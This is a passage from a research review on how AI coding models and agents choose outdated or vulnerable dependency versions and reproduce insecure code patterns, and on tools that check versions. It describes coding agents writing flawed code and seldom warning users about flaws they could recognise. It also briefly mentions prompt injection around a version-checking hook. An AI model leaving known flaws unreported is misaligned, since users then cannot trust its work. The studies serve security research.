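Wang and colleagues tested three changes to the comment-format prompt. The first added an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. The second supplied a version for each library the task was expected to need. Software selected these versions in advance, taking the newest release without a known CVE or, if every release had one, the release with the fewest. The third supplied the same versions along with excerpts from the libraries' documentation. The table gives task exposure in percent.

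| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid CVEs | Given versions | Given versions and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4 | 49.4 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.7 | 50.8 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
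| Qwen3-30B | 36.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7 | 49.9 | 27.6 | 26.6 |

The instruction to avoid CVEs lowered exposure by at most 2.2 percentage points. Exposure rose for four models, with the largest increase, 4.3 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changes this small are hard to tell from chance with only one answer per prompt.

An instruction can help when a model has the relevant information but does not use it, as when GPT-4o-mini switched to C++ after ranking the languages. To avoid a vulnerable version, the model would have to connect a particular release to the CVEs that affect it, which Wang and colleagues argue it cannot do from memory. One reason may be that most manifests that name `requests` 2.31.0 don't mention vulnerabilities, and an advisory often gives only the first fixed version, so the reader has to work out that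 2.31.0 is affected. A model could be trained on both texts without ever seeing the version number next to the CVE.

A model given the versions doesn't need that knowledge, since it only has to copy a number. Some exposure remained, partly because about 9% of the libraries had no release without a CVE. Models also used libraries that were not on the supplied list. For these, they either chose a version themselves or gave none, and where they gave none the researchers again substituted the latest release. The remaining 11% to 28% therefore includes more than the tasks in which a model ignored a safe version.

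Supplying the versions also helped the code run. On BigCodeBench, the share of answers that installed and passed the type checker rose from 16–77% to 79–92%. The share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the tests rose from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4, which had few installation problems to begin with, fell slightly, from 49% to 47%. Adding documentation made little further difference. The search for relevant excerpts used the wording of the task, which often did not mention the functions the model would need.

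Developers can get much of this benefit by looking up each version a model suggests in a vulnerability database. Wang and colleagues recommend doing this with a tool such as pip-audit, which checks a project's Python packages. They also reported their findings to the models' developers. OpenAI's support staff replied that its models had no built-in check for known vulnerabilities (CVEs) when suggesting versions.

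### What counts as a safe upgrade

Wang and colleagues found 1,289 different vulnerable library versions. For 1,226 of them (95%), every release with the same major version number had at least one CVE. They conclude that to avoid known vulnerabilities, developers will usually have to move to a new major version, which may require changes to the code.

This conclusion is too strong, because a release counts as safe only if it has no CVEs. Suppose version 2.1 of a library has six flaws, two of them rated Critical, and version 2.8 has one, rated Low. Upgrading to 2.8 would remove nearly all the danger, but this measure would show no improvement. The criterion also becomes harder to meet over time, because researchers keep finding flaws in old releases.

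The criterion also excludes some routine upgrades, such as the step from `cryptography` 41 to 42, only because the major number changes. Some of the 1,289 combinations are probably substitutes such as Django 6.0.1. These were already the latest releases, so a developer could not have upgraded them in February 2026.

The results were more hopeful for the researchers' remedy, which was to search all the releases of each library for one without a CVE. They found one for 91% of the libraries. To find out how difficult a safe upgrade is, they would have to measure how many serious flaws each upgrade removes and whether the generated code still works afterwards.

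### Sonatype's upgrade tests

Companies that sell dependency-security products have reported similar problems. One of them, Sonatype, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a different task in *From Guesswork to Grounded*. Sonatype gave the model a package's name and current version and asked it to recommend a version to upgrade to. The packages were for Python, JavaScript, Java and Microsoft's .NET, and came from business applications that Sonatype had scanned between June and August 2025.

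Of GPT-5's 36,870 recommendations, 27.8% named a version that did not exist. Each recommendation had to include a confidence level. The share naming nonexistent versions was 1.7% at high confidence, 19% at medium and 47% at low, but only 3.7% of recommendations were high-confidence. Sonatype calls the high-confidence recommendations "98% accurate", a figure that covers only whether the versions existed, not whether they were safe.

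In 345 cases, the recommended version had a worse security score than the current one. GPT-5 also recommended `color` 5.0.1, a JavaScript package release that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. Sonatype says the attack happened after the model's training data ended. If so, GPT-5 probably extrapolated from earlier version numbers, as other models did with NumPy 2.2.5, and happened to name a malicious release.

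Sonatype also calculated that the average security score of developers' applications would improve by 267% if they always installed the latest version, which a simple registry lookup can find, compared with 120% if they followed GPT-5. But Sonatype estimates that upgrading to the latest versions would take 314 hours of work per application, because new versions often break existing code.

### Fewer inventions, more caution

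Sonatype's 2026 follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 37,000 packages. Older models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented about a quarter of the versions they recommended, while the best of the newer ones invented about one in sixteen. Over the same period, the share of answers that recommended keeping the current version rose from about 17% to 33%.

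Sonatype argues that the newer models became more cautious without learning more about which versions exist. The figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Invented versions fell by about 19 percentage points, while recommendations to change nothing rose by about 16. Caution could explain most of the improvement only if nearly all the additional no-change recommendations came in cases where the newer models would otherwise have invented a version. Sonatype could test this by checking what the newer models recommended for packages where the older ones invented versions.

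Keeping the current version is often right. By Sonatype's count, 93% to 95% of the recommendations to do so were for packages without a known vulnerability. But Claude Opus 4.6 also recommended no change for 603 packages with a Critical or High vulnerability, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 536. The two models had 356 of these packages in common.

An upgrade can also make software less secure. Three models recommended upgrading vLLM, a program for running language models, from version 0.4.0 to 0.6.3. This upgrade raised the number of Critical and High vulnerabilities from 5 to 16. Sonatype recommended version 0.17.0 instead.

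Sonatype judged the models' advice using vulnerability data from February 2026, when some of the models were already a year old, so the training data of those models could not have covered every flaw. It also gives two inconsistent ranges for the number of Critical and High vulnerabilities left after a developer follows all of a model's advice. One is about 4,100 to 5,300 and the other is 10,830 to 14,325. Sonatype does not explain the difference.

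Sonatype then tested its own product, Sonatype Guide, which looks up real versions and their vulnerabilities. It gave the tool to GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, for 397 especially difficult packages. Nano invented 6.8% of its versions with the tool and 88.9% without it, but Sonatype had included about 220 of the packages because Nano had previously invented versions for them. Claude Opus 4.6 invented 32% without a tool. The test supports using a lookup, but Sonatype did not test whether a free lookup in the public registries would have worked as well.

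### Endor Labs' coding-agent figures

Endor Labs also sells software for managing dependency risks. For the company's annual report, *State of Dependency Management 2025*, Plate and Compagna (2025) tested coding agents on packages from the same four registries. Of the dependency versions the agents imported, 49% had known vulnerabilities and another 34% did not exist. Only about one in five was safe, meaning neither invented nor vulnerable (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*).

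The first two figures appear to be the worst results. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, the share of vulnerable versions ranged from 44% to 49% across models. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author has also written with Endor Labs, reports a range of 15.5% to 33.7% for invented versions. It describes tests of three models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, both with and without additional tools.

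Endor Labs' 49% may not be directly comparable with PinTrace's library vulnerability rates of 33% to 46% in the comment format, because PinTrace leaves invented versions out of the denominator. If Endor Labs' two headline figures describe the same set of versions, 49 of every 66 versions that existed were vulnerable, or 74%. The difference between that figure and PinTrace's rates could come from the choice of packages, the models or the vulnerability data.

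Plate and Compagna report that agents with tools chose safe versions three times as often. If the starting rate was one in five, about two in five of the chosen versions would still be invented or vulnerable. According to Resilient Cyber, telling the agent to choose non-vulnerable versions also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. This result is somewhat better than PinTrace's, possibly because an agent with tools can follow the instruction by looking something up.

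Both companies benefit if customers believe that models need outside help with dependencies. This interest matters little for the count of invented versions, which anyone with the models' answers could check against a registry. It matters more for Sonatype's security scores, because the company designed the score and then compared the models with a strategy that uses it to pick versions. PinTrace, from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, supports the companies' main point that a lookup works better than a model's memory. None of these tests measured how often a vulnerable version ends up in a finished project. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (2026) comes closer to that question by examining changes that agents made to real projects.

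## Insecure code patterns traced from public code to model output

A model can learn insecure code the same way it learns an old version number, by seeing it in many files. Because the flaw is in the program's own code rather than in a dependency, a tool such as pip-audit, which checks package versions, won't find it. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted vulnerable files in a training set but tested no models, while Wang and colleagues tested models without access to the models' training data. Tracing one flawed pattern from its first publication to model output can help connect these two kinds of evidence.

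Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, did this for a few lines of JavaScript that create a simple file server.

### A file server from 2010

The code runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. It is meant to serve visitors the files in one public folder. It adds the file path in a visitor's request to the folder's path and returns the file at that location. But the requested path can lead up into a parent folder, and the code doesn't check that the result is still inside the public one. A visitor can therefore read other files on the server, including ones that contain secrets. Security researchers call this flaw path traversal.

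The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found is a 2010 Gist, a snippet shared on GitHub. A developer commented in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone else tested the code and called it safe. The argument started again in 2018. The Gist has 543 stars and 204 forks.

In 2015, the code appeared in a community document for Mozilla developers, where it stayed vulnerable until 2022. It reached Stack Overflow in late 2015, on a page that now has more than 758,000 views, and appeared under another question in 2016. Users suspected a flaw there too, but nobody demonstrated it, and the code stayed up. Several Node.js courses also taught the code.

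Akhoundali and colleagues think that developers drew the wrong conclusion from their own tests. Browsers and common testing tools tidy up a path before sending it, so the test requests never reached the server in their dangerous form, but attackers can use other tools to send the path unchanged.

To find copies, the researchers searched GitHub for the code's typical keywords and found 40,546 projects. A scanner marked 8,397 files as possibly vulnerable. The researchers' software then tried to run each file in isolation and use it to read a test file outside the public folder. It got 4,489 programs running and read the test file through 1,756 of them. The true number of vulnerable programs is higher, because GitHub's search returns only part of its results and many programs did not start automatically. The researchers manually ran the 30 most popular programs that had not started and found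 that 9 were vulnerable.

The reported severity is probably too high. Akhoundali and colleagues give a median CVSS score of 9.1 (Critical). Under their scoring rules, a program can reach 9.1 only if an attacker can also crash it by requesting a huge file, which they confirmed for 484 of the 1,756 programs. The others should score at most 7.5, which is still rated High.

Of the 464 projects that received a full report, 63 fixed the flaw. Most copies therefore remain online, where later web crawls can collect them.

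### What the chatbots wrote

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked eight chatbots, counting Copilot's three modes separately, to write a file server without third-party libraries. They repeated each request ten times per chatbot and tried to attack the resulting programs.

| Request | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Follow-up in the same conversation: make it secure | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
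| Write a secure file server (new conversation) | 56 of 80 (70%) |

GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never produced a secure program. Asking for security after the program was written worked better overall than asking at the start, and only Copilot's creative mode showed the opposite. This may be because a model can search a finished program for a particular mistake, while the word "secure" in a first request doesn't indicate which mistake to avoid.

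The prompts contained no code to copy, so the flaw must have come from the models. Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the many public copies had contaminated the models. This is plausible, but they tested whether each program could be attacked, not whether it resembled the Gist. Joining the two paths is also the most obvious way to write a file server, so a model, like a human programmer, could make this mistake without having seen the Gist. The ban on third-party libraries may also have increased the number of vulnerable programs, because it excluded ready-made file servers that check paths.

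Training models with and without the vulnerable copies would give stronger evidence, but searching the answers for accidental features of the original, such as its variable names, would take less compute. Even then, it would be hard to say which copies mattered most. Akhoundali and colleagues could not tell whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials had more influence.

### Security functions with and without Copilot

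A developer can correct a model's code before using it. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied the programs that 44 professional developers produced with and without GitHub Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time.

Each developer had two hours for two Java tasks and could use Copilot for only one of them. One task was to open a connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The other was to use Google's OAuth system to get a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox. For each task, 22 developers had Copilot and 22 did not. All could search the web and knew that the researchers would assess security.

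Copilot helped developers write working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it. But two reviewers manually checked the working and nearly working programs and found none in either group that were fully secure.

TLS 1.0, TLS 1.1 and the older SSL protocol have known weaknesses. In the connection task, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it either selected one of these or didn't specify a version. Mousavi and colleagues count both as misuse, but if a program doesn't specify a version, Java uses its default, which may be secure. Outdated encryption may therefore have been common, but the combined figure doesn't show how many programs would have used it.

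No connection program checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, and no Gmail program included either of two standard protections against forged or intercepted authorisations. Both groups always made these mistakes, so the results can't show whether Copilot makes them more likely. The developers without Copilot could read the same kinds of tutorials and forum answers that models train on, which might explain why the two groups had similar results. Mousavi and colleagues did not trace any of the code to its source.

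Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later continued 38 of the saved conversations by asking Copilot to review the code against security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 TLS version problems and 42% of the missing name checks. It did not add either of the missing protections to the Gmail programs.

The request for security worked much better for TLS versions than PinTrace's instruction to avoid CVEs did for library versions, perhaps because warnings about old TLS versions are common in the training data. If so, such requests work best when the model has often seen the relevant advice.

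### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, regularly tests models on 80 short programming tasks. Each task can be solved securely or insecurely, the prompt doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the answers. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models wrote secure code in about 55% of cases, almost the same as two years earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning did so in 70% to 72%.

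The average depends heavily on the choice of tasks, which cover four weaknesses equally. Models passed 86% of the tests for obsolete encryption algorithms and 82% of those for unsafe database queries. They passed only 15% for cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text can run as code on a web page, and 13% for log injection, where it can create false log entries. If three quarters of the tasks had covered encryption and databases, the same pass rates would average about two thirds. Veracode's claim that nearly half of AI-generated code contains a known vulnerability therefore applies only to its test tasks.

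The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The four pass rates average 49%, but with equal numbers of tasks they should average 55%. These rates may cover a different set of models.

Java had the lowest pass rate of the four languages, at 29%, compared with 57% to 62% for the others. Veracode suspects that models learned too much from Java code that predates modern security practices, but it did not test this. Old public code presumably also contains plenty of obsolete encryption, which the models mostly avoided, so a pattern's frequency in training data can't fully explain the results.

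Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models tested over four years. Because that average includes all the older models, it would hide much of any recent improvement. Of the eleven new models, six passed only 50% to 53% of the tests, while the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%.

An independent study, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), shows more progress. It tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three generations from each. The study used *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark that runs a functional test and an attack on every program. The benchmark has 119 tasks covering 31 weaknesses, and each model answered every task 100 times without being asked for secure code.

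For single answers, the researchers measured

gap = F − S

where F is the share of programs that pass the functional test and S is the share that pass both tests. The gap is thus the share of all programs that work but are insecure. It fell from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's main models it hardly changed, from about 0.31 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

But Google's newer model also wrote far more working programs, with F rising from 0.69 to 0.94. The share of working programs that were insecure (the gap divided by F) fell from about 44% to 30%, a clear improvement for a developer who keeps only code that works. In all seven families, the newest main model also wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest one did.

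Santos de Moura and colleagues agree with Veracode about log injection, which remained in nearly all the working programs from almost every model. The two tests show different overall trends, probably in part because half of Veracode's tasks concern the two weaknesses that models handle worst. CWEval results may also overstate the progress, since the test is older than most of the models and its tasks may have been in their training data.

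Results were much worse on code from real projects. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), fewer than 6% of five models' first attempts were both correct and secure, and none succeeded on cryptography. Veracode's 86% for encryption is compatible with this result because Veracode only looked for obsolete algorithms, while RealSec-bench also requires the code to work.

Newer models still often write code that is vulnerable to path traversal. On CWEval's path traversal tasks, at least half of each newest-generation model's working programs were vulnerable, except for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, some of the C and C++ prompts included example code that unpacks an archive without checking paths, and the models reproduced it. In those cases, the models may have copied the flaw from the prompt rather than learned it in training.

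### Flaws copied from the surrounding code

Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same kind of copying in a Python task involving YAML, a common configuration file format. The prompt imported an unsafe function for loading YAML files, and about four in five working programs used it. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, no working program had the flaw. But the two languages also differ in other ways, including the code that models have seen in training.

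In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training from the effect of the project by giving the same coding agent the same task in two versions of a project. The model's training is the same in both, so a consistent difference in its code must come from the project.

In the more realistic experiment, the researchers removed code from 20 places in five C and C++ projects where developers had once made a memory error, then asked agents to write it again. Each task had two versions, one with the necessary safety check in similar code elsewhere in the project and one without it. The researchers counted an answer as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original error no longer triggered it.

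All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. Wang, Huang and colleagues had found a comparable effect with deprecated functions, which models used far more often after outdated code.

The 35.4-point difference combines the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code, because there was no neutral version of the project for comparison. It also doesn't measure the effect in an average task, since Sun and colleagues chose only places with similar code elsewhere in the project.

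The other experiment did have a neutral version. Three agents each wrote 96 web applications, each either by itself or in a project with up to five existing applications that the new one didn't need. Insecure applications in the project lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was probably smaller here because the agents could do the task without reading the other code. Existing applications whose flaws did not apply to the new one made little consistent difference, which suggests that agents copy specific patterns rather than becoming careless in general.

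Instructions changed how much the agents copied existing code. In the C and C++ projects, asking them to follow the existing style widened the gap in how often they wrote secure code in secure and insecure projects to between 39 and 55 percentage points, depending on the agent. Warning them about bugs in existing code, or reminding them about security in general, reduced the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure every time in the secure projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

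Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, so they often had the knowledge to recognise it. The question may have helped by suggesting that something was wrong. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would report the same flaw in safe code.

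The researchers asked the agents, in separate copies of the same conversations, why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the answer was that the agent had followed similar code with the same kind of flaw. A model's explanation of its own output can be wrong, but this explanation is consistent with the experiment's results.

The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. A developer who accepts such an answer adds another insecure example to the project, which the next agent may copy. Sun and colleagues warn that flaws could build up this way, although they tested only one round of changes. They recommend fixing known flaws before giving an agent new work. Their results with secure neighbouring code suggest that the repaired code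 would then serve as a good example.

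## What coding agents do with dependencies in practice

A coding agent can avoid recalling version numbers by letting a package manager choose them. npm, for example, picks the release the registry marks as `latest`, or an older one if `latest` does not work with the installed version of Node.js. It then writes a range such as `^19.3.1` into the manifest. According to npm's *Config*, the caret allows minor upgrades, so a later installation can move to 19.4.0 but not to 20.0.0. If the agent types a version number itself, that number comes from the model's memory or from another file the agent has read.

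*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them, and more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands. Most of these commands dealt with files and version control, so the figure doesn't show how often agents install packages. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, so a version number can easily enter a project without a person typing it.

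### Dependencies in agents' pull requests

Two studies examined dependencies in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Both used 33,596 pull requests from the public dataset AIDev, all written by agents for 2,807 GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) dates these requests from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of them and Anthropic's Claude Code only 459, so the results mostly describe Codex as it worked more than a year ago.

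*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) analysed 26,760 pull requests in TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go and C#. Agents added at least one library import in 29.5% of them, counting standard libraries. They imported an external library in 21.8%, but only 345 requests (1.3%) added a new dependency to a manifest. A plausible reason for the difference is that agents working on an existing project can usually import packages it already has. Twist and Zhang also suggest that agents avoid new packages because they often have trouble installing them.

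The 345 requests added 2,128 dependencies, and 75.0% of these had a version number or range. Twist and Zhang describe this as good practice, but they did not check which versions the agents chose. A version that a model recalls from memory can be old and vulnerable, as PinTrace showed, and specifying it is then worse than naming the package without a version.

The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow range in Twist's earlier study of models without tools. In that study, every model received the same tasks and had no existing project to work from. The pull requests came from 1,832 projects whose developers had already chosen most of the libraries, so much of the variety may come from the developers. The new dependencies, which are better evidence of the agents' own choices, included 1,119 different packages, although much of this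 variety came from a few pull requests that created whole new projects.

### Known-vulnerable versions in real projects

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found 117,062 dependency changes in the agents' requests and in 6,618 requests by human developers, across seven ecosystems (registries with their packages and tools). For each dependency that a request added or updated, they checked whether that version had a published vulnerability before the date of the request.

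| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among these | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Patched version already available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Major upgrade needed to reach a patched version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

Both rates are far below PinTrace's, which is unsurprising because PinTrace used only libraries with recorded vulnerabilities and made the models supply version numbers.

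The need for major upgrades is the clearest sign that agents choose older versions. If a model recalls a release from two years ago, the maintainers may have since released a new major version and stopped fixing the old one. An agent could also have copied the old version number from elsewhere in the project, much as agents copy insecure code. A pull request shows only the final manifest, so readers can't tell from it which happened.

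*Update from Hell* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to upgrade a dependency and repair whatever stopped working. The task was difficult even for the strongest combinations of model and agent software. The 36.8% figure, however, covers all 924 vulnerable versions, including about 124 that had no patched release at the time, so some of these upgrades only became possible later.

The comparison with human developers is weak, because Singla and colleagues do not know whether the two groups worked on similar tasks. Human requests contained an average of 9.6 dependency changes, and agents' requests contained 1.6. The human sample may therefore include many large clean-ups in which a developer updates every package. Such clean-ups would lower the human developers' share of vulnerable versions and raise their number of fixes, even if agents chose versions just as well for the same task.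 A few very large requests could also strongly affect either percentage.

The gap also disappears for Critical vulnerabilities. The versions chosen by agents contained 290 of them and those chosen by humans contained 305, or about 7.7 and 7.6 per 1,000 dependencies added or updated. For High-severity vulnerabilities, the rate was 16.7 for agents and 7.1 for humans.

Kraishan used a closer comparison group, human requests from the same projects and months as the agents'. He looked for suspicious patterns in the code itself, such as a password written into it, rather than at dependencies. Agents did slightly better, with such patterns in 2.9% of their requests and 4.6% of human ones. The agents' rates ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose requests were also much larger. An average over all agents, like the one in Singla and colleagues' study, can hide differences of this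 size. A fair test would give agents and developers the same tasks in the same projects.

### Why the two studies count so differently

Singla and colleagues classify 45% of the agents' dependency changes as additions, or about 24,000. Twist and Zhang found only 2,128 additions in the same dataset.

The choice of languages can explain only a little of this difference. The 6,836 requests that Twist and Zhang left out would have to average more than three additions each to make it up, whereas the requests they included averaged 0.08.

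A likelier cause is how the studies treat lock files. A package manager uses a lock file to record the exact version of every installed package, including dependencies of dependencies, so one command can add hundreds of entries. Twist and Zhang ignore these files. Singla and colleagues say they analysed manifests but do not mention lock files. If their software counted some lock files, that would explain the many additions and perhaps also the high average for human requests. The 2.46% would then partly reflect versions that a package manager chose.

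Twist and Zhang's count may also be too low. Only 9 of the 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript requests added a dependency, although 2,847 imported an external library and these languages are known for their many small packages. The rate for C# was about 50 times as high. Twist and Zhang's software may have missed entries in `package.json`, or counted only the manifests for a project's main language.

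Both explanations are guesses. Running the two programs on the same hundred requests would test them. Until then, 1.3% is best read as a minimum for how often agents add dependencies.

### Stale versions by ecosystem

Sharma and colleagues tested two newer coding agents in a controlled setting, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They took the ten most downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems and wrote a one-line task around each package. The task for NumPy, for instance, was to set up a Python project for heavy calculations with arrays and matrices. No task mentioned a dependency or a version.

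Each agent attempted each task three times. Because an agent could write the feature itself instead of using a package, the researchers counted only the runs in which it declared the expected package. This left 146 of 180 runs for Opus and 139 for DeepSeek.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
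| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, supplies more than half of the stale runs for both agents. Without it, the rates are much lower:

Opus: (42 − 30) / (146 − 30) = 12 / 116 ≈ 10%

DeepSeek: (54 − 30) / (139 − 30) = 24 / 109 ≈ 22%

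Most of the remaining difference between the agents comes from Maven. Excluding Maven as well brings the rates to 7% for Opus and 6% for DeepSeek.

Whether the agents used current versions depended on how they obtained them. For Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust, they mostly used commands such as `uv add` and `go get`, which look up the latest release. In a few Python runs they typed an open-ended range, which also allows the latest release. The stale Rust runs were those in which the agent typed a version number instead of running `cargo add`. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents wrote every version from memory.

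In Maven projects, Opus checked the central registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek checked it in 14, often for only one framework, and wrote the other versions from memory. DeepSeek used version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit in all three runs, although the latest release was 6.1.3.

A lookup did not always help. DeepSeek twice queried a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found that the newest release of a database library was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

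These results suggest that tools remove much of the bias. The Python tasks are the best evidence, since PinTrace found many old Python versions when models had to write the version numbers themselves. The npm result is weaker because it comes from only about three tasks per agent.

A stale version was not always a bad choice. Both agents picked an older release of a Go package because newer ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. They usually chose an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on Java 7, for a similar reason. The study also counts a version as stale however long ago the next release came out, and it does not report how many of the stale versions had known vulnerabilities.

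### Whether a floating tag is stale

The GitHub Actions result depends on how terms are defined. Many steps in a job on this service use ready-made components called actions. The agents specified versions of these with short tags, such as `actions/checkout@v4`, when the latest release was v7.0.1. These tags float, meaning that the maintainers normally move `v4` to each new 4.x release.

Sharma and colleagues count the tag as stale because it never resolves to version 7, and they treat the range `pandas<3` the same way. The agents had also clearly relied on old knowledge, since a lookup would have shown three newer major versions. The 60 stale runs are convincing evidence that models write outdated versions from memory.

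These runs are much weaker evidence about security. Unlike a project pinned to one exact release, a project that uses `v4` automatically receives any fix the maintainers publish for version 4. The danger of using the tag depends on how long they keep fixing that old version. Combining these runs with the exact pins in Maven and Rust projects is therefore misleading, and the rates of 10% and 22% better indicate how often the agents chose an old version of an ordinary package.

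The researchers' tool suggests replacing the tag with a hash that identifies one exact state of the action's code. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can point `v4` at malicious code but cannot change what the hash refers to. But the hash also excludes later fixes, so it is out of date after the next release unless a person or a bot updates it.

### Blocking a stale version

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks versions while the agent is working. It uses a hook, a program that the agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point, in this case just before the agent changes a manifest or runs an install command.

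YUL reads the dependencies in the planned change and looks up the latest stable release of each in the registry. It blocks the change if a package does not exist, if a pinned version is older than the latest release, or if a version range excludes that release. The agent then receives a message such as "numpy 1.26.4 → 2.5.4" and has to try again, and YUL checks the new attempt too. YUL allows install commands that don't specify a version.

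This is stricter than an instruction in the prompt, which a model can ignore. With YUL installed, Opus first wrote a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 such runs (96%). GitHub Actions again strongly influences these figures. Without it, the results are 10 of 13 for Opus and 25 of 25 for DeepSeek.

Two of Opus's three failures involved a rarely used part of the Rust manifest that YUL does not read. In the third, Opus kept an older release for compatibility.

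DeepSeek's two failures occurred because the suggested releases were newer than its training data. In 11 runs it flagged a possible prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. It usually accepted the suggestion, sometimes after checking the hashes against GitHub, but in one run it wrote that "v7 doesn't exist". Old training data can thus lead a model to reject correct information about a new release, as well as to write an old version.

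Sharma and colleagues attribute the suspicion to the way OpenCode presents the message, as an error with no named source. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as if they came from the user, and Opus never objected to them. This explanation is reasonable, but DeepSeek and Opus ran in different agent software, so the difference could also come from the models. Running DeepSeek in Claude Code would help distinguish the two explanations.

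The success rates are based only on version numbers, not on whether the finished program works. This matters for the deliberate choices. DeepSeek ended on the latest release in every stale Maven run. If these runs included the Kotlin task, YUL probably pushed it to a release that does not support Java 7, and that would count as a success.

### Newest or safest

The newest release can also be dangerous. In September 2025, an attacker stole an npm maintainer's login details and published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and about a dozen other packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the packages together had more than 2 billion downloads a week, and the malicious versions stayed online for about two hours. During that time, YUL's rule would have blocked an older, harmless version of `chalk` and directed the agent to the malicious one.

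Some developers therefore wait a few days before they adopt a release, which gives others time to discover problems. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, has offered this delay, called a cooldown, since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects (9%) had adopted it by the end of April 2026. Most used one delay for all updates, usually seven days. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (July 2026) announced a three-day delay for all projects that do not choose another. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately.

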